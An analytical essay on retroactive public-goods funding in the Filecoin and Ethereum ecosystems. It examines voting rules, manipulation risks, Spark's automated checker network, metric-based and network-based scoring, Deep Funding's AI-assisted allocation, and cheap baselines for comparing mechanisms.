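I don't think this shows the voters misjudged impact. Cervone admitted that developer months were a very rough measure, and the count went back to 2021, while the round covered only six months. The briefing also told badgeholders to ignore effort and reward the gap between a project's impact and the money it had already received. Suppose a large team produces $100,000 of value and already has $90,000 in grants, while a volunteer produces $15,000 of value and has no grants. The volunteer should get $15,000 under that rule, and the team $10,000. Large projects probably had more existing funding, so some flattening would be correct, but it is hard to tell how much because nobody audited the funding figures applicants supplied.

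Overlapping claims are harder to dismiss. At least three teams claimed part of the work in each of several central Filecoin repositories, and Titan Storage and Titan Network both pointed to the same repository. In *Fil RetroPGF Feedback*, Cervone, writing as ccerv1, called this the biggest challenge of voting. A badgeholder may know that Lotus is valuable but be unable to separate the value of one improvement from the value of maintaining the whole program.

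Cervone recommended limiting claims on the same repository, asking for comparable evidence, and judging projects against specific goals. Applicants had supplied 886 links, over 300 of them to GitHub, and the rest had little in common. Hypercerts could make it clearer who had done what, but Cervone expected closely related claims to remain difficult for an average voter. Round 3 still paid four entries with "Curio" in their names a total of about 25,200 FIL, more than the largest single award, though the entries may well represent different work.

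### Two studies of the voting rules

Optimism used quadratic voting in its first round, the mean in its second, and versions of the median in the next two. Two studies from 2025 compared these rules and made different recommendations.

In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tentatively preferred quadratic voting with a changing group of voters. The Optimism Foundation partly funded the study, which combined proofs with 10,000 simulated rounds of 133 voters and 374 projects. Each simulated voter had a few strong preferences.

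One proof shows that opponents can lower a project's average score when people who abstain are left out of the average. If ten people have voted for a project, two opponents can reduce its average by about a sixth by each giving it a tiny vote. FIL-RetroPGF's first round had this weakness, though it used whole-number votes and required at least five voters. The study also found a weakness in quadratic voting. If two voters each spend 100 credits on a different project, each project gets 10 votes. If they agree to split their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets about 14. Rotating the voters makes such bargains harder to sustain but loses some experienced judges.

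In the simulations, attacks by groups of projects produced manipulation scores of about 0.25 under quadratic voting and more than 9,000 under the mean and median. I would not put much weight on that gap, because the simulations don't compare attacks of equal strength. In the published formulas, the attack on quadratic voting changes only the votes of the colluding projects' supporters, while the attack on the mean and median also reduces everybody else's votes to almost nothing. If four projects shared the entire pool equally, the score would be about 9,200.

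In *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) used artificial votes and a simplified set of real votes from Optimism's fourth round, in which 108 voters divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects. They recommended the majoritarian phantom rule, a way of making medians add up to the budget.

Suppose three voters divide 100 tokens among three projects:

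| Project | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Median | Median scaled up to 100 | Majoritarian phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 55.6 | 50 |
| Y | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 33.3 | 30 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 11.1 | 20 |

The medians add up to only 90. Scaling them up fixes the total but rewards dishonesty. If B claims to want 40, 60 and 0, the scaled awards become 50, 37.5 and 12.5, which are closer to what B really wants. The recommended rule instead adds four artificial votes to each project: two at 100, one at 0 and one that moves until the medians of all seven votes add up to 100, which here happens at 20. Under this rule, the same lie changes the awards to 40, 30 and 30, which B likes less than the honest result.

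Briman and colleagues found that their rule was harder to manipulate by bribing, adding or removing voters, and that a single voter had less influence over the result. But a minority can lose out completely under this rule. If two voters give everything to one project and a third gives everything to another, the third voter's project gets nothing. Briman and colleagues also acknowledged that the practical gains over Optimism's median rules were often modest.

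The study tested how close each rule came to a "ground truth", and the recommended rule ranked third, behind quadratic voting and the mean. But this truth was the shared starting point from which the researchers generated the artificial votes. A rule can therefore score well by recovering an opinion that voters share, even if that opinion is wrong. For Filecoin, I would worry less about choosing between these rules than about giving badgeholders better evidence.

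### Grants alongside the rewards

Protocol Labs' public goods programs also include ProPGF, which makes grants for future work on Filecoin. Filecoin (2025) announced $3.68 million for 14 teams in the first batch. In the second batch, Filecoin gave $3,220,200 to 16 of 102 applicants. In August 2026, Filecoin (2026) announced up to about $1.4 million for 19 projects through December. The three announcements total about $8.3 million, compared with roughly $1 million for FIL-RetroPGF's first round.

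The stated reason for having both FIL-RetroPGF and ProPGF is that retroactive rewards recognise past impact, while ProPGF funds future priorities and pays teams as they reach milestones. A team that maintains essential software has to pay its engineers before any badgeholder votes, and FIL-RetroPGF doesn't guarantee how much it will receive afterwards. ProPGF's third batch concentrated on what Filecoin calls its "kernel", the functions that the network cannot operate without. Filecoin's *ProPGF Batch 3 Call for Builders* separately offered $2 million to outside teams.

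## Automated evaluation and later attempts to build on the framework

Human scoring takes up people's time in every round. Spark, a system for checking whether users can download data from Filecoin, left the scoring to software. Many of Filecoin's storage providers had taken on large data sets under a program called Fil+ and agreed to keep them easy to download. Because the "sealed" copy that Filecoin's storage proofs require is slow to unpack, a provider also has to store an ordinary "hot" copy. Filecoin's core software doesn't enforce the agreement, and according to Spark, users could download only a tiny fraction of this data before the checks began.

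Filecoin had more than 47 million active storage deals, so checking even a useful sample would take a lot of computing power and bandwidth. If a single team did the checks, everyone else would have to trust its figures. Spark paid volunteers to do them instead. Anyone could install a desktop app called Station, which downloaded sample files in the background, and earn FIL for the checks. Station announced in November 2023 that operators would start earning once they installed the app (Station, 2023). At the time, Spark was the only job the app offered.

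Spark directly applies Protocol Labs' model, and its payment system, Meridian, is named after the framework's three steps, "measure, evaluate, reward". The Meridian team wanted to build reusable parts for several projects with the same problem, including Saturn, a network for delivering web content, and Bacalhau, which ran computations.

### How Spark scores and pays a checker

A checker (a volunteer's computer) tries to download a file from a storage provider and reports the outcome. Spark's *Measurement* explains that a service stores each round's reports in an ordinary database and puts a "root hash" on the blockchain. This hash is a short fingerprint computed from all the reports, so changing any report would change it. Checkers can use it to confirm that the round includes their own report.

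According to Spark's *Evaluation*, the evaluation service then looks in each report for proof that the checker had the data, runs other fraud tests, and combines each checker's work into a single score. It submits the scores to the Meridian contract, a program on Filecoin's blockchain that pays the checkers from what funders have deposited.

The proof of possession should catch a checker that reports downloads it never made. To deter people from running thousands of copies of the program, Spark relies on the scarcity of IPv4 addresses, the older kind of internet address. Extra copies are worth running only if each address earns more than its rent. Spark also has many checkers test the same file and compares their reports. If a cheat controlled a fifth of all checkers and Spark picked each group at random, the cheat would have a majority in about 10% of groups of three, but in only about 1%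 of groups of eleven.

The scoring program always gives the same result for the same reports, and the reports are public, so anyone can rerun the program to check the scores. This is a large advantage over a panel of voters, because nobody can check the voters' reasoning this way.

Some trust is still necessary. The root hash can reveal that somebody altered a report after the round, but not whether the report was true. Somebody also has to keep the full database available, because nobody can reconstruct the reports from the hash. Although Spark at one point describes the contract as the evaluator, in the detailed steps a separate service calculates the scores. Rerunning the program would expose a false score but wouldn't by itself stop the contract from paying rewards based on it.

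These safeguards also address only whether the checks took place. More checks by volunteers benefit Filecoin's users only if the results help them avoid bad providers or push providers to improve. Spark automated the scoring of checkers, but funders still had to decide how much the checking was worth.

### Who would pay for the checks

The Spark team called funding "arguably the most challenging part" of the project. It noted that most earlier networks of paid volunteers had gained little traction because they couldn't find lasting funding. An earlier version of Spark's documentation mentioned a possible link to Filecoin's block rewards. The team later considered tying Spark to the allocation of Fil+ storage, or creating a fund in which storage providers would put down a stake and earn money by meeting service targets. It also discussed a Spark token.

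Vaughan (2025) announced in *Filecoin News 102* that Station and Spark had merged into Checker Network, which would run similar checks for other networks. Rewards totaled 1,000 FIL a month across the whole network, according to Checker Network's *Crowdsourced Network Intelligence*. Six months of rewards would be 6,000 FIL, about 3% of what FIL-RetroPGF awarded in its first round. If FIL were worth $2.50 and 5,000 checkers shared the rewards equally, each would earn 50 cents a month. Rewards that small make renting extra addresses unprofitable, but they also give honest volunteers little reason to stay.

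The volunteer version of Spark had ended by August 2025, by which time a notice on Checker Network's *spark-checker* (2023) stated that the code was no longer maintained and that Spark continued "in a permissioned architecture", which normally means that only approved operators can take part. This makes the checks easier to manage but gives up the open membership that made Spark an interesting test. Space Meridian, the company that spun out of Protocol Labs in early 2024 and built Spark, now lists it as past work and concentrates on a content delivery service. Whether Spark was still running in 2026 is unclear.

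Filecoin may also end Fil+, the program whose deals Spark checks. The *Solstice* proposal would do this and redirect part of the block rewards to services that bring in paying customers, as measured by payments on the blockchain. These rewards resemble the steady income that Spark's team was looking for, but a checking service would qualify only if it helped attract payments. The system would also need to prevent services from paying themselves to collect rewards. A service that could pay itself $100, lose $1 in fees and collect $3 in rewards would make $2 each time, giving it a reason to continue.

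### Voting on metrics instead of projects

Most public goods are harder to verify than a download. Open IE, a tool that a team built at the ETHGlobal Waterloo hackathon in 2023, counted how many other packages depended on each software package, along with its downloads, recorded changes, contributors and GitHub "stars", which are similar to likes. The scoring was still automatic, but according to ETHGlobal's *Open IE*, people set the weight of each metric through quadratic voting.

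Suppose a voter spends 90 credits on dependent packages and 10 on downloads. The votes are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the metrics get weights of 75% and 25%. Package A has 80% of the dependents and 20% of the downloads, and package B has the reverse. A receives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65% of the money, and B gets 35%. The same calculation works for any number of packages, so the voters' workload hardly grows with the number of applicants.

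But a voter who prefers B can swap the credits and reverse the result. Open IE made this easy by reordering the list of projects as the weights changed. According to the practitioner's notes in *Impact Evaluators*, judges who vote on metrics "just play with numbers" until their favourites win. Hiding the projects' names during voting would help, though anyone who knew the field could probably guess some of them.

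### Passing scores along a network

Open IE scored each package separately. *Implementing Generalized Impact Evaluators Through Network-Based Attribution* proposes scoring contributors, their work and the people who assess it as one network. Each link might represent a contribution, a review or a usage figure. The score of a node n is:

s(n) = sum over all incoming links of s(u) × ω × α(u)

Here u is the node at the other end of the link, s(u) is its score, ω is the weight for that type of link, and α(u) is the authority of u. Authority depends on u's node type and can be adjusted for a particular person or organisation.

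Take a network of three nodes: a software library, a reviewer who has validated it and a signal that tracks its use. The proposal's sample settings give validation links a weight of 0.8 and signal links 0.6. They give a trusted reviewer an authority of 1.2 and a signal 0.7. If the reviewer starts with a score of 10 and the signal with 20, the library's score is:

10 × 0.8 × 1.2 + 20 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 9.6 + 8.4 = 18

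The starting scores of the reviewer and the signal have to stay fixed. Neither has incoming links, so the formula as written would reset both scores to zero, and the library would then lose its score too. Someone therefore has to decide where the points come from, and this decision matters at least as much as the weights.

Loops cause more trouble because they can raise scores without any new work. The sample settings give organisations that members govern by vote an authority of 1.5. If two of them validate each other, each pass multiplies their scores by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so after ten passes both have about six times as many points. The network proposal describes its method as a generalisation of PageRank, Google's original formula for ranking web pages. PageRank prevents this growth by making each page divide a limited amount of influence among its links, and the proposal would need a similar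 limit.

It would also write each round's scores back into the network, so that past results affect later ones. That could reward a long record of good work, but would also preserve early mistakes.

### Deep Funding

Buterin's Deep Funding also starts from a network, this one of software dependencies. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes an initial map of about 40,000 links between open-source projects in the Ethereum ecosystem. For each link, the question is how much of the credit for one project belongs to another that it relies on. If a cryptography library deserves 30% of the credit for an application, and an arithmetic library deserves 20% of the credit for the cryptography library, the arithmetic library gets 6% of the application's credit.

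Because 40,000 links are too many for a jury to judge, contestants submit AI models that assign a share to every link, and human jurors compare a random sample. The models that best match the jurors' judgments determine how the money is divided. Buterin put up $250,000 for the first round, of which $170,000 was for projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for open-source entries.

Deep Funding arose separately from Protocol Labs' framework. David Gasquez, who wrote *Impact Evaluators* and took part in both Deep Funding's modelling competition and a related prediction market, classifies it as an impact evaluator. The label fits reasonably well, since the system measures relationships between projects, evaluates them with models and jurors, and pays by the result. In practice it has been simpler than the design. Gasquez reports in *Deep Funding* that organisers have so far compared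 projects directly by their impact on Ethereum, without needing the full network of relationships.

The main weakness was the jurors' comparisons, which Gasquez found inconsistent, noisy and expensive to collect. Organisers asked jurors how many times more valuable one project was than another, which people find difficult to answer consistently. A juror might rate A at three times B and B at twice C, which implies that A is worth six times C, but then rate A at only twice C.

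The formula for combining the jurors' answers also greatly affected the results. Suppose three jurors think A is worth 2, 2 and 100 times as much as B. Using the median, 2, gives A 67% of the money, while using the geometric mean, about 7.4, gives it 88%. In the pilot, one repository of Ethereum design proposals received a weight of 30%, and jurors thought some of the weights were unreasonable.

Noisy answers also make it hard to pick the best model. If two models match jurors' answers on 70 and 75 of 100 comparisons, the difference could easily be luck, and with dozens of entries the winner is likely to be one of the luckier ones. In the prediction market, where traders bet on the final weights, a project might profit by pushing up its own weight at the last minute. An extra 1% of a $170,000 pool is worth $1,700, so a project that lost $500 on the trades would still gain $1,200.

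### The 2025 research retreat

Some of the people working on these ideas met in Iceland for the two-week Impact Evaluator Research Retreat in July and August 2025. Members of Protocol Labs, the Ethereum Foundation and GainForest led it. Beacon Labs counted 25 participants from 17 countries, including mathematicians, professors and blockchain developers. Everyone had to produce a paper or a prototype.

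*Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Impact Evaluator Research Retreat (IERR) with Counterfactual Perspective* (2025) gives slightly different figures: 24 researchers at $6,250 each, or $150,000 in all, and 22 papers. It classes eight of the papers as new work that the retreat made possible and the other 14 as work that it sped up. The cost per paper depends on how much credit the retreat gets for those 14, which is the same attribution problem that the participants had come to study. It is $18,750 if only the eight new papers count, and about $6,800 if all 22 count equally.

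The work included a study of Gitcoin donors that pointed out problems with quadratic funding, analyses of impact evaluators as a public goods game, and proposals for a second version of hypercerts. Beacon Labs itself contributed ScaffoldIE, a prototype that lets a grant program run several impact evaluators with different rules and adjust how much money each distributes.

At the same retreat, some participants wanted to rename the framework MERIT. One objection in *A Collection of MER-Iters* is that the old name, "Generalized Impact Evaluator", might suggest only a scaled-up version of the impact evaluations that development economists carry out. The confusion matters because those studies try to estimate what would have happened without the program, while an impact evaluator can pay people without doing so. Neither MERIT nor MER-Iters has clearly replaced the old name, which Beacon Labs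 kept in its account for consistency. No second retreat seems to have followed in 2026.

### Gaming and the choice of metric

Several of the framework's sharpest critics also use it, and their most common worry is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Under Open IE, a team could split one software change into ten or ask friends for stars. Under Deep Funding, Gitcoin warns, projects could add unnecessary dependencies or copy popular projects to improve their position. Spark is less exposed because software can verify most of what it pays for, but its checkers still have an incentive to complete valid checks whether or not anyone uses the results.

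Gasquez's *Impact Evaluators* argues that there is no "stable state", because each repair gives some group a reason to find the next weakness. It suggests running several scoring methods on the same data, letting people choose among the results, and using some rounds to try new metrics. It also recommends simple, fixed rules with few parameters, which leave less room for hidden favours. That conflicts with trying new metrics, because each one gives somebody another chance to choose a metric that helps their friends.

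Even with automation and good figures, somebody has to decide whether downloads should count for more than dependent packages, and why. Gasquez calls this a matter of human judgement and governance, and thinks communities should spend more time discussing the metric and less on the mechanism for allocating money. The notes also warn against the McNamara fallacy, which is choosing a metric because it is easy to measure. Open IE's metrics look vulnerable to this, since a program can collect all five.

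### Comparing mechanisms with a cheap baseline

A complicated mechanism may also be no better than a simple one. *Impact Evaluators* compares this to medical prediction, where logistic regression, a standard statistical method, matched much more elaborate neural networks on tables of clinical data. dwddao and colleagues likewise list how allocation methods compare as an open question.

In March 2026 Gasquez proposed a procedure for testing allocation mechanisms. Organisers would first agree on what "better" means, such as agreement with judgements they had held back, stability across repeated runs, or cost. They would then publish a low-effort alternative, which could be an equal split, a random allocation, an expert's choices after one afternoon, or the output of a simple AI agent. Reviewers would compare the allocations without knowing which method had produced each one, and organisers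 would study where the mechanism had gone wrong. Gasquez argued that people judge mechanisms anyway, but without an explicit test they tend to reward confidence and insider status.

FIL-RetroPGF's first round shows why the baseline matters. The median award was 1,925 FIL, close to the 1,991 FIL each of the 99 winners would have received from an equal split. The vote gave some projects much more or less than that, and those differences may have been right. But nobody asked independent reviewers to compare the two allocations blind, so it is hard to say whether the 30-plus badgeholders divided the money among the winners better than an equal split would have.

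An even more obvious baseline for Deep Funding is to pay projects directly based on its jurors' comparisons, without a prediction market. *Deep Funding* raises this option for cases where the comparisons already connect all the projects. Gasquez wanted a falsifiable claim that Deep Funding is superior, but no results from the kind of comparison Gasquez proposed seem to have appeared yet.

Such a test would need a reasonable number of reviewers. If 13 out of 20 preferred the elaborate method, that would be weak evidence, because if everyone were guessing, at least 13 would choose it about 13% of the time. The test would also have to include the cost of running each method. With a budget of $100,000, a process that costs $30,000 leaves $70,000 for projects, while an equal split that costs $1,000 leaves $99,000. The expensive process would have to achieve about 41% more with each dollar it awarded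 to match the equal split.
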